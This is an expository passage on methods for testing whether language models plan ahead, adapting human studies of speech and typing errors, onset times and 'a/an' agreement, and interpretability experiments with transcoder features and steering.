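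Dell and colleagues explain the effect of practice with a model in which a plan activates the present element strongly and the next one weakly, while the previous element keeps some leftover activation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the present element has an activation of 1 and the past and future elements have 0.2 each. If practice doubles the strength of the plan's connections, the present rises to 2 and the future to 0.4, but the past stays at 0.2. Relative to the present, the future is still at 0.2, while the past has dropped to 0.1. If slips occur in proportion to these ratios, the total number of slips falls by a quarter and the share that are anticipations, A/(A+P), rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

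According to this account, anything that lowers the error rate should raise the share of anticipations. Vousden and Maylor found this relationship across their groups and speaking rates, with a correlation of −0.62 between the share and the logarithm of the error rate. Pianists fit the account only partly. More skilled and more practised players made fewer errors, and a higher share of those errors were anticipations, but a faster tempo didn't lower that share. Testers could look for the same relationship between error rate and share of anticipations in copies of a language model saved at different stages of training.

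### Competitive queuing

Dell's model explains which neighbours intrude, but a full theory must also explain how the elements are produced in order. Most recent theories of short-term memory explain this with competitive queuing, which Hurlstone and Hitch describe in detail in *How Is the Serial Order of a Spatial Sequence Represented?*

Suppose someone has to recall the letters K, R, B and T in order. Before the person speaks, all four letters are active at once, with strengths that reflect their order, say 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The letters compete, and the person says the strongest one, K. The mechanism then suppresses K, which leaves R as the strongest, and the cycle repeats until no letters remain. Without suppression, K would stay the strongest and the person would keep repeating it.

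Random fluctuations in strength produce errors. If B briefly rises to 0.85 after the person has said "K", it exceeds R's 0.8 and comes out too early. The mechanism then suppresses B, which leaves R the strongest, so the person says K, B, R, T. Neighbouring letters have similar strengths, so they swap places more often than distant ones, which matches the errors people make.

After people recall an item too early, they usually go back to the one they skipped. Rhodes, Bullock and colleagues (2003) call this fill-in in *Learning and production of movement sequences*. If someone recalling R, X, K, H, Z, B begins with "R, X, H", the next letter is more likely to be K than Z. A chain wrongly predicts Z, because Z follows H in the list.

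Recordings from monkeys support the idea that several elements are active together. Bruno Averbeck and colleagues (2002) recorded groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while monkeys copied shapes stroke by stroke. Each stroke had its own pattern of neural activity. Before the monkey began to draw, the patterns for all the strokes were present at once, and they were stronger for strokes that would come sooner. Rhodes and colleagues, who include Averbeck, call the match with competitive queuing striking. Hurlstone and Hitch also count the recordings as direct support.

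*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes a later experiment that points to a somewhat different code. Monkeys steered a cursor through a maze, and before they moved, separate groups of prefrontal neurons represented the first, second and third movements. One neuron might respond to "left at the second step" and another to "left at the third step". The movements were again represented at the same time, but their order depended on which neurons were active, not only on how strongly.

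A language model has no built-in mechanism for suppressing words it has already written, and those words stay in its input. It could still learn to give them low probabilities. If it also queued the coming words, then when it is about to write the first word of a list, it should give the second word a higher probability than the third, and the third a higher probability than the fourth. Testers can check this directly because the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

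### Slips from a network without a built-in plan

A system can make human-like slips without a hierarchy of plans. Earlier models of everyday action had such a hierarchy, with a unit for "prepare instant coffee" that activated units for steps such as adding sugar, which activated single movements. Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, instead trained a recurrent network that had no units for making coffee or adding sugar. At each step, the network received information about its surroundings and produced one action, and its recurrent connections carried its internal state to the next step.

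After the network learned the task, Botvinick and Plaut degraded its internal record of context. Mild damage led to errors like the slips of a distracted person. More severe damage led to disorganised behaviour like that of patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who struggle to carry out routine tasks with objects. By contrast, a leading hierarchical model needed one kind of damage to omit steps and another to repeat them.

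Botvinick and Plaut describe capture errors, in which a familiar sequence takes over from the intended one. Someone who had recently played cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went on from "8, 9, 10" to "Jack, Queen, King". The recent actions evidently led into the wrong sequence. A mechanism that chooses each step based on the previous steps would naturally make this mistake, and a language model generates text this way. A similar error may have occurred when *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, could put a selection of US presidents in order. The model sometimes included presidents who were not in the selection, possibly because it followed the full list from its training.

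These results make human-like errors weaker evidence for a hierarchy of plans, but the network may still have learned some kind of plan. Its internal state might have specified later actions even without built-in units for them. Hurlstone and Hitch classify Botvinick and Plaut's later recurrent network for recalling lists as a competitive queuing model, although it had no built-in suppression or position markers. So a network may learn to queue its actions, and counting its errors will not reveal how.

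### Getting a language model to make errors

A test based on errors can't be scored if the model makes none. People slip on a four-word phrase if they say it fast enough, but current language models can correctly recall far longer sequences. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, to recall lists of digits in order. All nine were perfect on lists of up to 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) also found nearly perfect recall.

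One remedy is to give the model more work. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, copy a text of random words while replacing certain words according to a set of rules. About 62% of its answers contained omissions or insertions. Kutomanov counted 414 skips, in which the model left out a passage and carried on after it, and 80 returns, in which it wrote an earlier passage again. The paper also records 77 loops, in which the model repeated a line or word hundreds of times, and 297 cases in which neighbouring lines merged or changed order.

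Skips and returns differ from the anticipations and perseverations in human speech. A person who says "moot and mouth" still says "and mouth" in the right place, whereas a model that skips a passage has lost its place in the text and continues from the new one. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the proportion of skips, 414/(414+80) or 0.84, with the lower proportion of anticipations for ordinary speakers.

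Testers could also add random noise to a model's hidden states, as Botvinick and Plaut did to their network's record of context, or limit what the model can consult. Wang and colleagues had models store the material in a memory with only four entries and then answer from that memory alone, which brought the models' scores closer to human ones. Errors in this setup may come from what the model failed to store and have little to do with how it orders elements.

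Raising the temperature also produces more errors, but the extra ones come from the random draw. It is better to read the probabilities directly. Suppose that at the second position of a list, the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.97, the words due later a total of 0.02 and the word already used 0.005. A thousand draws would produce, on average, 20 anticipations and 5 perseverations. Adding up the probabilities of each type of error over many lists gives a score even for a model that almost never makes an error.

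### Slips that are only copying mistakes

In all the list experiments above, the prompt contains the later items. If the model outputs one of them early, it may have copied from the wrong place without planning ahead.

The way models seem to copy can produce such errors. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, suggest that a model looks for an earlier passage that resembles what it has just written and then writes whatever followed that passage, rather than counting its way to the next item. Given the list "red cup, blue hat, red pen", a model that has just written the first "red" may continue with "pen", because "red" appears twice in the list. A tester would record an anticipation, although the model only matched the wrong "red".

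To test the idea, Wen and colleagues built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block of 4 to 10 symbols and then changing some symbols at random. Three leading models copied the strings less accurately when more of the repeats remained exact. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in leading models, which copied random letters almost flawlessly but often wrote far too many letters or stopped early when copying long runs of one letter. The surplus letters come from a failure to keep count, although they look like perseverations.

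Other biases can produce errors that look like perseverations. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in every model it tested, earlier material interfered with recall of later material more than the reverse, whereas people usually show the opposite pattern. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that pythia-70m, a very small model, tended to repeat the most recent noun, as in "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or Germany".

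A model can't copy a later element word for word if the prompt never shows it. For example, the prompt could ask for one-word answers, in order, to four clues: the colour of a ripe banana, the capital of France, the animal that barks, and frozen water. The correct output is "yellow, Paris, dog, ice". If the model writes "yellow, dog", it cannot have copied "dog" from the prompt, which doesn't contain it.

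The model may still have used the wrong clue. To check, testers could run a second version with the same four clues and an instruction to leave out the one about the animal. Both versions contain the clue, but "dog" is due next only in the first. If "dog" wrongly appears at the second position more often in the first version, the presence of the clue cannot explain the difference.

Testers also need to control for the order of the clues in the prompt, because a model that favours early clues would seem to perseverate. In half the trials, they can ask for the answers in reverse order. The answer to the first clue then comes last, so the same bias would produce anticipations. A tendency towards either error that persists in both orders depends on the order of the output.

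Sorting tasks avoid showing the model the correct order, but their errors are hard to interpret. In the presidents task, GPT-4.1 had to arrange a shuffled list by date. If it put a president too early, it may have had the wrong date for that president.

### Slips learned from people

Models learn from text that contains human mistakes, including typing errors such as "teh" for "the", famous slips printed in books about language, and errors in transcripts of speech. *Back to the Future* (2025), for example, takes cases of speakers substituting one word for another from the Switchboard telephone conversations. If anticipations outnumber perseverations in this material, a model that imitates it could show the human pattern without having anything like the human mechanism.

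New sequences reduce the risk, since the model cannot have read slips in lists that nobody had written before. Testers should also avoid asking the model to behave like a person. When Wang and colleagues tried this with digit lists, an instruction to simulate a human participant made no difference to any model, and an explicit reminder that people forget things made only a few more human-like. When models retold a short story, the reminder made most of them noticeably more human-like. Errors made after such a reminder may reflect what a model has learned about human memory.

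### Coding the errors

Dell, Burger and Svec's rules for coding errors, which Vousden and Maylor reprint, can also be applied to words in a model's output. The examples use the phrase "five frantic fat frogs".

| Output | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| fat frantic fat frogs | Anticipation | "fat" belongs only later |
| five frantic five frogs | Perseveration | "five" belongs only earlier |
| five fat frantic frogs | Exchange | Two words have traded places |
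| four frantic fat frogs | Substitution | "four" is not in the phrase |

Coders look for exchanges first. If the intruding element belongs both before and after the error, they code the error by the nearer source. If the two sources are equally near, they put the error in a separate category and leave it out of the score.

Skips and loops need their own categories, as do items that come out late without being repeated. In K, B, R, T, the R is late, but the person says it only once, so it is not a perseveration. The distinction affects the score. Hurlstone and Hitch report that in list recall, items come out too early about as often as too late. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because when every item appears exactly once, any item that moves forward pushes another back. Counting late items as perseverations would therefore pull the score towards 0.5 whatever the mechanism. (Small models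 also make errors of fit, such as "a" before a noun that needs "an", and these don't belong in a count of ordering errors.)

For long outputs, coders first have to align the answer with the correct text. Kutomanov's method starts with lines that match exactly. It then pairs the remaining lines between them if more than half the words agree, and counts the rest as omissions or insertions. Comparing lines by number would fail because one inserted line shifts every line after it.

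Exchanges are harder to interpret in language models than in people. When a person says "five fat frantic frogs" instead of "five frantic fat frogs", both misplaced words may come from one fault in the plan. A model that has written "five fat" takes those words as input for its next prediction, and can then complete the exchange by writing the missing "frantic". Since identical text leads to identical hidden states, the model would do the same if a tester had typed "fat". The second error is therefore a reaction to the first, and testers should count only the first. For the same reason, fill-in is weaker evidence of a queue in a model than in a person.

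An error can also lead to more errors. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Amit and colleagues on long answers, in which about half of the later units were correct when 15% of the preceding ones were wrong. Testers can avoid this by supplying the correct words up to each position and recording only what the model would write next. An error at one position then no longer affects later ones, but this procedure cannot detect exchanges.

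### The score and its baseline

A score means little until testers know what chance would produce. Suppose a sequence has $n$ different elements, and an error occurs at position $i$. There are $n-i$ later elements and $i-1$ earlier ones that could intrude. If all of them are equally likely to do so, the expected share of anticipations is

$$\frac{n-i}{n-1}.$$

At position 2 of 6, four of the other five elements come later, so an error that picks one of the five at random has a 0.8 chance of picking a later element. At position 5, the chance is 0.2. If errors are spread evenly over all six positions, the average is 0.5.

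Now suppose a model makes 40 anticipations and 20 perseverations, for a score of 0.67.

| | Observed | Expected if chance is 0.5 | Expected if chance is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipations | 40 | 30 | 48 |
| Perseverations | 20 | 30 | 12 |

If the 60 errors were spread evenly over the sequence, the model's 40 anticipations are more than expected by chance, which would produce 40 or more only about 0.7% of the time. But if all 60 errors occurred at position 2, 40 anticipations are fewer than expected, because chance would produce 40 or fewer only about 1.1% of the time. In that case, each of the four later elements intruded 10 times on average, while the single earlier element intruded 20 times.

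When errors occur at several positions, testers can add up the expected share for each error. For 30 errors at position 2 and 30 at position 5, chance would give 24 + 6 = 30 anticipations, and 40 would again be high. These percentages treat the errors as independent, so testers should compare whole lists instead if one list can contribute several errors.

In *The Role of Inhibition in the Regulation of Sequential Action*, Li, Lindenberger and colleagues dealt with the problem by designing an experiment with equal numbers of opportunities for anticipations and perseverations. Thirty-two adults learned an order of seven kinds of symbol, such as letters, numerals and Chinese characters, then watched a stream of symbols and pressed a key for the first kind, then for the second, and so on. A card with the order stayed in view, so nobody had to remember it. The researchers divided the errors at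 each distance by the opportunities at that distance. People responded too early to the next kind of symbol more often than they responded again to the one they had just finished.

People in this experiment also made more errors with the most distant symbols than with some nearer ones, so human intrusions are not spread evenly. Models may have a different bias. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that Mamba models, which use a different design from most chatbots, recalled the beginning and end of a sequence better than the middle. If only neighbouring elements intruded, chance at position 2 would be 0.5 instead of 0.8. The formula is therefore only a starting point, and testers should estimate the baseline from control trials.

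In the clue task, that means comparing how often "dog" appears at the second position when it is due next, when it has just been used, and when the instructions exclude it. If "dog" appeared there more often when it was due next than in either of the other two cases, which serve as controls, that would be the clearest sign of preparation available from errors. It would still not show forward planning as defined earlier, since a model might raise the probability of "dog" at that moment without having represented the word any sooner.

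## Tests based on the time taken to start

A person who has to say "bay, rum, track, cow" takes slightly longer to begin than a person who has to say only "bay", even if both have had several seconds to prepare. The first word is the same, so the extra time must be related to the words that follow it. This sign of a plan doesn't depend on mistakes. A language model also takes a measurable time to produce its first token, but that time is almost no use for learning about the rest of its answer. Testers would need to measure something else, and the substitutes described below are proposals.

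### From a tennis ball to lists of words

*On producing sequential movements and actions* (Verwey, 1994) describes an experiment that Henry and Rogers published in 1960. They measured how quickly people began three movements when they knew in advance which one to make. The simplest was to lift a finger. The second was to reach forward and up to grasp a hanging tennis ball. The most complex had two changes of direction and contact with three targets. People took 20% longer to begin the ball grasp than the finger lift, and 7% longer to begin the three-target movement than the ball grasp.

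Henry and Rogers concluded that people store patterns of movement in a kind of memory drum, and that more complex patterns take longer to read out. Later experiments supported only part of this. Verwey reports that the 20% difference arose because an arm is harder to set in motion than a finger, while the 7% difference seems to depend on the number of parts in the movement. Fischman points out in *Unraveling the Mystery of the Memory Drum Theory's "C" Response* that Henry and Rogers made a critical error in describing the most complex movement in their original paper.

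In a 1977 review, Stuart Klapp objected to the method because people who know the movement in advance can prepare it before the signal, so their onset time may not include the preparation. Klapp preferred experiments in which the signal tells people which of several responses to make. According to Verwey, Klapp cited findings that onset time in such experiments rose with the number of syllables in a word, the accuracy of a short aimed movement and the duration of a key press, but did not rise when people knew the response in advance.

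Kerr failed to replicate the key-press finding in 1979, and Klapp and Greim confirmed in *Technical considerations regarding the short (dit)-long (dah) key press paradigm* (1981) that it was unreliable when people received feedback like Kerr's about how long they had pressed. Critics also objected that a person who must choose a response needs time to recognise the signal and make the choice, apart from any time spent planning a sequence. Verwey concludes that the two sides were studying different processes. Onset time mainly reflects how long people take to read out a prepared plan if they know the sequence in advance, but it also includes putting the plan together if they don't.

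Saul Sternberg, Stephen Monsell, Ronald Knoll and Charles Wright (1978) made the most precise measurements. In the speech procedure, as Wright describes it, a list of words appeared on a screen for several seconds, and the speaker then had two or three more seconds to prepare. Two evenly spaced warning signals led up to the signal to start. On 10 to 20% of trials there was no start signal, which discouraged people from starting early. Speakers earned bonuses for finishing the list quickly and lost credit for stumbles. Most experiments used four or six people, but each person completed a large number of trials over many days.

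Onset time rose in nearly a straight line with the number of elements $n$:

$$\text{onset time} = a + b \times n$$

Here $a$ is a constant that includes the time to detect the signal, and the slope $b$ is the delay that each element adds.

| Task | $a$ (milliseconds) | $b$ (milliseconds per element) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking digits in random order | 277 | 7.3 |
| Speaking one-syllable nouns | 251 | 11.1 |
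| Speaking two-syllable nouns | 258 | 10.2 |
| Typing letters with alternating hands | 200 | 14.9 |
| Typing letters with one hand | 223 | 4.1 |

Speakers needed about 284 milliseconds to begin saying a single digit and 321 to begin a list of six. With nouns, each extra word added almost the same delay whether the words had one syllable, such as "bay", or two, such as "baby", although the longer nouns took about 88 milliseconds more to say. The delay before speaking depended on the number of words and hardly at all on their length.

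Grudin and Larochelle (1982), in *Digraph Frequency Effects in Skilled Typing*, followed the typing procedure with four skilled typists and found very similar effects of length. The typists were slower and less accurate on strings with rare letter pairs than on real words, but they didn't take reliably longer to start typing the strings, so onset time doesn't reflect every kind of difficulty.

### What the slope measures

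In a reflex chain, "bay" needs only its own trigger, so it should start equally fast whether zero or three words follow it. If the time to start increases with the number of words that follow, something about those later words already affects the speaker at the start.

The speakers had seconds to prepare, so the time taken to start doesn't measure how long the plan takes to make. Sternberg and colleagues proposed that a speaker builds a complete program before the signal, with one part for each word. At the signal, the speaker has to find the part for the first word, which takes longer when there are more parts. The speaker might check them one by one. If the right part is equally likely to be anywhere among $n$, the average number of checks is $(n+1)/2$. At 22 milliseconds per check, each additional word would add 11 milliseconds. Wright notes that there is no compelling evidence for this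 kind of search, and other mechanisms could produce the same linear increase.

The proposal also predicts that a longer list should slow down every word, not only the first, because the speaker would have to search again before each one. For one-syllable nouns, each additional word in the list added about 12 milliseconds to the average time per word, close to the 11 milliseconds it added to onset time. Typists showed the same pattern. Even when only one letter remained to be typed, the interval before it was longer if the string had more letters.

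A flat slope is harder to interpret, because people who show one are presumably still planning. Wright reports that typists still had a slope after typing the same string 20 times in a row, but according to Rhodes and colleagues it disappears after about 300 practice trials. They also note that typists copying continuous text don't consistently pause longer before long words. Verwey suggests that practice joins the elements into one unit, which a person can prepare in a single step.

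The slope also levels off once a sequence exceeds about four to six elements, and in some experiments people began longer sequences sooner than shorter ones. Verwey explains this by proposing that people prepare the beginning and work out the rest as they go. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement, also have a flat slope. Rhodes and colleagues report that these patients' first keypress took no longer than the later ones, so they may have prepared very little in advance. A flat slope in people can therefore come from a very well-prepared sequence or a barely prepared one.

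### Pauses in the middle of writing

Onset time covers only the start of a sequence, while keystroke logs record every pause. Rosenbaum and colleagues cite experiments in which people paused longer before a larger group of movements, as if they had to unpack the group before carrying it out. Writers also pause longer on average before a sentence than before a word, and longer before a word than between letters. This pattern could mean that writers stop to plan each unit before typing it, but it doesn't prove that they do.

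Roeser and Torrance argue against this in *Flow in mind, flow in fingers*. With colleagues, they analysed six sets of keystroke data from children and adults, some of whom were writing in a second language. About half the intervals at word and sentence boundaries lasted around 150 milliseconds, whereas people take about a second to start typing a single noun in response to a stimulus. The writers could not have planned the next sentence in 150 milliseconds, so they must have been planning it while typing the previous one.

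An average can hide the difference between fluent intervals and hesitations. If half the pauses before sentences last 150 milliseconds and half last 1,050, the average is 600 milliseconds, though none of the pauses is close to that length. Roeser and Torrance therefore recommend modelling the data as a mixture of the two kinds of interval. In all six datasets, the mixture predicted the intervals better than a model with a single kind. On this view, difficulty in planning the next sentence mainly makes a hesitation more likely, and planning that is fast enough not to delay the writing can't be detected from the timing.

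### Why a model's delay is uninformative

A standard language model passes every token through the same layers, whatever it is about to write. Wu and colleagues contrast this fixed amount of processing per token with the way people speak. One part of the cost does grow, because the model also draws on all the earlier positions. With $t$ tokens already in the text, the work for one more token is roughly

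$$C(t) = A + Bt,$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the model's design. The formula contains no term for the length or complexity of the coming answer.

Suppose a tester sends the prompt "List two fruits" and then "List eight fruits". If the prompts have the same number of tokens, the model does the same amount of computation before it writes "apple" in both cases. The first token might still take 400 milliseconds to arrive for two fruits and 550 for eight, because the servers were busier or the company ran the second request on different hardware.

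A direct copy of the Sternberg experiment would mislead in the opposite direction, because onset time would rise with the number of words even for a model that prepared nothing. If the prompt is "Repeat: bay, rum, track, cow", a longer list makes a longer prompt, which takes more time to process. The human speakers had finished reading the list before the clock started. A tester could imitate this by having the model process the list first and starting the clock at a later "go", but the term $Bt$ would still produce a small slope.

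The pauses between a model's tokens are also poor evidence of planning. Some services use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. This speeds up predictable passages, so a log of the output would show pauses before surprising words. Those pauses would reflect how often the small model's drafts were rejected.

A flat slope is not evidence against planning either, because a model can use the same amount of computation for different things. Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer models on a task that shows this. At each position, a model received a random number and a switch. The correct output was the number itself when the switch was off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers $x$ when it was on. In one version the switch was on only 1% of the time, so the model had a 90% chance of never needing the sine of a given number.

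The ordinary model learned to compute each sine as soon as the number arrived, although the output at that position did not need it. Wu and colleagues also trained a model without the part of the learning signal that rewards early computation for helping later outputs. In the 1% version, this second model's error was 1.10, against 0.096 for the ordinary model and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero. Both trained models had the same layers and did the same amount of work at each position, so timing them would not have shown which one was preparing for later outputs. For the same reason, a probe might read the length of a coming answer from hidden states that took no longer to compute.

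### Counting reasoning tokens

Many models write out reasoning of varying length before they answer. Testers could count the tokens in this reasoning instead of measuring time, which would remove the effects of hardware and server load. They would ask for answers of two, four, six and eight items, keep the prompts equally long, and fit the same kind of line to the token counts that Sternberg and colleagues fitted to starting times.

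The table gives invented averages for such an experiment. This model writes out its whole answer twice in its reasoning, at five tokens per item.

| Items in the answer | Reasoning tokens | Tokens in the two drafts | Remaining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 148 | 40 | 108 |
| 6 | 172 | 60 | 112 |
| 8 | 200 | 80 | 120 |

The average answer has 5 items and the average reasoning has 160 tokens. The slope is the sum of the products of the deviations from these averages, divided by the sum of the squared deviations in the number of items:

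$$b = \frac{(-3)(-40) + (-1)(-12) + (1)(12) + (3)(40)}{9 + 1 + 1 + 9} = \frac{264}{20} = 13.2$$

The intercept is $160 - 5 \times 13.2 = 94$, so the fitted line is 94 + 13.2 × items. But two drafts, each using five tokens per item, account for 10 of the 13.2 tokens per item. Any model that writes a draft will produce a positive slope, because a longer answer has a longer draft. Without the drafts, the line is 94 + 3.2 × items.

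Testers can remove the drafts by marking every passage of the reasoning that lists items from the final answer and counting only the rest. They should also look for partial drafts and drafts in a different order. The remaining text may still get longer with the number of items even without planning, for example if the model adds a remark like "apple is a fruit" after each one. Telling the model not to write a draft is simpler, but the model may write one anyway or approach the task differently.

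Testers can check the correction with a comparison like the one between "bay" and "baby", by repeating the experiment with items of three tokens instead of five. If the model still writes two drafts, the drafts add 6 tokens per item, and the raw slope falls from 13.2 to 9.2. The corrected slope should stay at 3.2. If it changes as well, the testers have probably failed to mark some copies of the answer.

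Klapp's dispute with the critics also applies here. A model asked for eight suitable fruits may write more reasoning because it has to find them, as in the human experiments where people had to choose a response. Testers can separate this from preparing the sequence by giving the model the items and their order in the prompt. But many models would then probably write little or no reasoning, since they can copy a list without preparing the whole of it, and the test would have nothing to measure.

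Averages can hide a mix of short and long runs, as they do with human pauses. Suppose a model writes either 40 or 240 reasoning tokens, whatever the length of the answer. If it writes the short version in 60% of runs for two items and 20% of runs for eight, the averages are 120 and 200, the same as in the table. Only the chance of the long version has increased. Testers should therefore run each prompt many times and look at the whole distribution. They should also keep any setting for reasoning effort the same throughout.

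### What written reasoning can conceal

Even a clear slope in the length of the reasoning would be evidence only of explicit planning, which is not the kind Lashley had in mind. If a model writes "I'll start with apple and end with plum" in its reasoning, it can look back at "plum" at the end of the list. The length of the reasoning doesn't show whether the hidden states specified "plum" before the model first wrote the word.

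The model may also have chosen its answer before it began to reason, and written the reasoning to fit. The number of reasoning tokens would then reflect how much justification such an answer usually gets. Testers can check for this by cutting the reasoning off at several points, including before its first word, and making the model answer immediately. If it gives the same eight items in the same order with no reasoning as with 200 tokens, the reasoning probably did little to determine the answer. The test works best when many answers are acceptable, because the model might reach a single right answer with or without the reasoning.

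A model could also choose an order for the eight fruits without mentioning it in its reasoning, so short reasoning does not show that the model had no plan.

### Layers and repeated passes

Another substitute uses the model's layers. A model normally converts only the top layer's hidden state into scores for the next token, but a tester can apply the same conversion at every layer and record the earliest layer from which the model's eventual first token always scores highest. In a model with 40 layers, "apple" might score highest from layer 22 onward when the prompt asks for two fruits, and from layer 26 onward when it asks for eight.

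If "apple" became the most probable token at a later layer when it started a longer list, the delay would resemble a longer onset time. The most likely explanation, though, is that the model is less sure of the first word, which doesn't require a plan. A token tends to become the most probable at a later layer when other tokens are nearly as probable. Testers should therefore compare only cases in which the first token is the same and ends up with about the same probability. The conversion to token probabilities is also designed for the top layer and can give misleading results at lower layers. A first token that settles early doesn't show that the model has prepared only that token, because the remaining layers may be working on later words.

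In models that vary their computation per token, the amount of computation before the first token is the closest match to human onset time. Some designs pass the hidden states through the same block of layers repeatedly until they meet a stopping rule, and others skip the upper layers when the lower ones are enough to predict the token. Testers could count the passes or layers that such a model uses before its first token and fit a line relating that count to the number of items in the answer.

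The result depends on the stopping rule. If the model stops as soon as it is confident about the next token, the count measures the difficulty of that token, and preparation for later tokens should not affect it. A slope would be stronger evidence of planning if the rule could also depend on the rest of the answer, for instance because training had rewarded the model for the quality of whole answers. Testers would again need to match the first tokens and their probabilities, and use prompts of equal length.

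Researchers could also count the passes before each later item. In the human experiments, a longer list slowed every word by about as much as it delayed the first. If a model used extra passes only before the first item, it might be preparing the list once and then following it. If it used extra passes before every item, it might be searching a stored plan, as Sternberg and colleagues proposed, or working out the rest of the list afresh each time, and counting passes cannot distinguish between the two.

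## Tests based on early words that must fit later ones

People who pick up an upside-down glass to fill it usually grasp it with the thumb pointing down. The grip is awkward at first, but it leaves the hand in a comfortable position once the glass is upright. Rosenbaum and colleagues call this the end-state comfort effect and cite it as evidence that even a single movement has a plan that specifies the final posture. In an experiment by Rajal Cohen and David Rosenbaum (2004), people moved a plunger from one shelf to another. The higher the target shelf, the lower they gripped the plunger. Speakers also adjust sounds to fit later ones, as Raymond Kent described in 1983. In "construe", for example, the lips round early.

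The closest equivalent in text is a small word whose form depends on a later one. English writers choose between "a" and "an" by the first sound of the next word, and between "is" and "are" by whether the subject that follows is singular or plural. Spanish writers choose between "el" and "la" by the gender of the noun. In each case, the writer has to pick the form before writing the word that determines it. Researchers have tested language models on such words several times.

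This kind of test was difficult to run on early models. *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a search for a prompt that would make GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, favour "an". The smallest version never did. A larger one gave "an" a probability of 64% after a prompt in which someone picks a pear from a pear tree and then climbs an apple tree. But the prompt already contained the word "apple", so the model could have relied on that word instead of preparing for one of its own.

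### Building and scoring the items

A good test prompt leads the model to one particular word without containing that word. Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects for their test of "a" and "an". Each prompt had a completed example, such as a sentence ending in "is a therapist", followed by an unfinished one, such as "Someone who heals sick pets is". Without the example, models often wrote something other than an article.

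Testers also need to confirm that the model knows the later word. If it can't work out that someone who heals pets is a vet, its choice of article is not evidence about whether it plans. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by supplying the correct article and recording the noun that followed. In the test itself, they recorded the model's most probable token right after "is".

Of the 458 nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore scored each form separately by recall, the share of items requiring that form on which the model chose it.

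The test of "is" and "are" used small subtractions, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". In this test, "is" was the rarer form. The table gives the results for Qwen-3 models of different sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B), the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model size | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | None, always "a" | Failed |
| 4B | Partial | Just below chance |
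| 8B | Partial, higher than 4B | Perfect |
| 14B | Over 80% | Perfect |

The small models could do the subtraction. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model wrote the correct number, and the small ones did so even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". But the small models could not use the number when choosing the verb. A model can therefore have the ability to work out a later word and still fail to choose an earlier word that fits it.

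Training on a task seems to matter as well as model size. Hanna and Ameisen also tested base models, which have had only next-token training. These were slightly better at "an" than the versions with further training, but much worse at "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is because the article task resembles ordinary text, while arithmetic is a focus of the later training. Results were weaker on the Spanish test, where no model's recall of "la" exceeded 60%, perhaps because Qwen-3 is less capable in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

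### Removing and boosting the noun

A language model can choose "an" correctly without having committed to a particular noun. To find out whether a representation of the noun influences the article, researchers have to change that representation.

Hanna and Ameisen did this with transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate part of a layer's computation into a large set of features. Most features are zero on any given text, and each ideally responds to a single concept. The researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the word "is" and either it raised the score of the expected noun or that noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

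They then set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. On items that needed "an", setting the features to zero made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on items that needed "a". As a control, they changed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Setting these to zero occasionally did harm, but boosting them didn't help.

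The difference between "an" and "a" makes sense if "a" is the model's default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a" starts with a score 4 points higher than "an", and that the features for a noun add 6 points to the article it requires. With "accountant", "an" is then 2 points ahead, which gives it a probability of 88% if these are the only two options. Removing the noun features lowers the probability of "an" to 2%. With "bookkeeper", "a" is 10 points ahead, and removing the features still leaves it 4 points ahead, with a probability of 98%. A correct "a" is therefore weak evidence of planning, because the model would probably have written it without the noun features.

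The planning features, such as those for "accountant", seem to influence the choice of article mostly through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an", rather than by raising the article's score directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features while they changed the planning features, which left only the direct influence. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features did harm as often as it helped.

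These experiments measured only the article, so they are evidence of backward planning. In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen boosted planning features while models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the corresponding noun, which is evidence that the same kind of feature can also produce the noun.

The 4B and 8B models also responded to boosting, so they seem to have the link from noun to article. But they had far fewer planning features active when they failed on "an" items than when they succeeded. Their main problem may be that they don't represent the noun strongly enough before they produce the article.

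Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar experiment in Chinese, where a number and its noun usually have a measure word between them, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle". They replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the least successful model and 52% in the most successful. The effect was about half as large with the other features frozen, so the direct route matters more here than with English articles. This may be because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. The experiment used only ten sentences.

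### Steering towards a different answer

Maar and colleagues applied a simpler method, which doesn't require transcoders, to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten pairs of nouns in which one takes "an" and the other "a", such as "eye" and "heart". They steered in both directions, which gave 20 ordered pairs.

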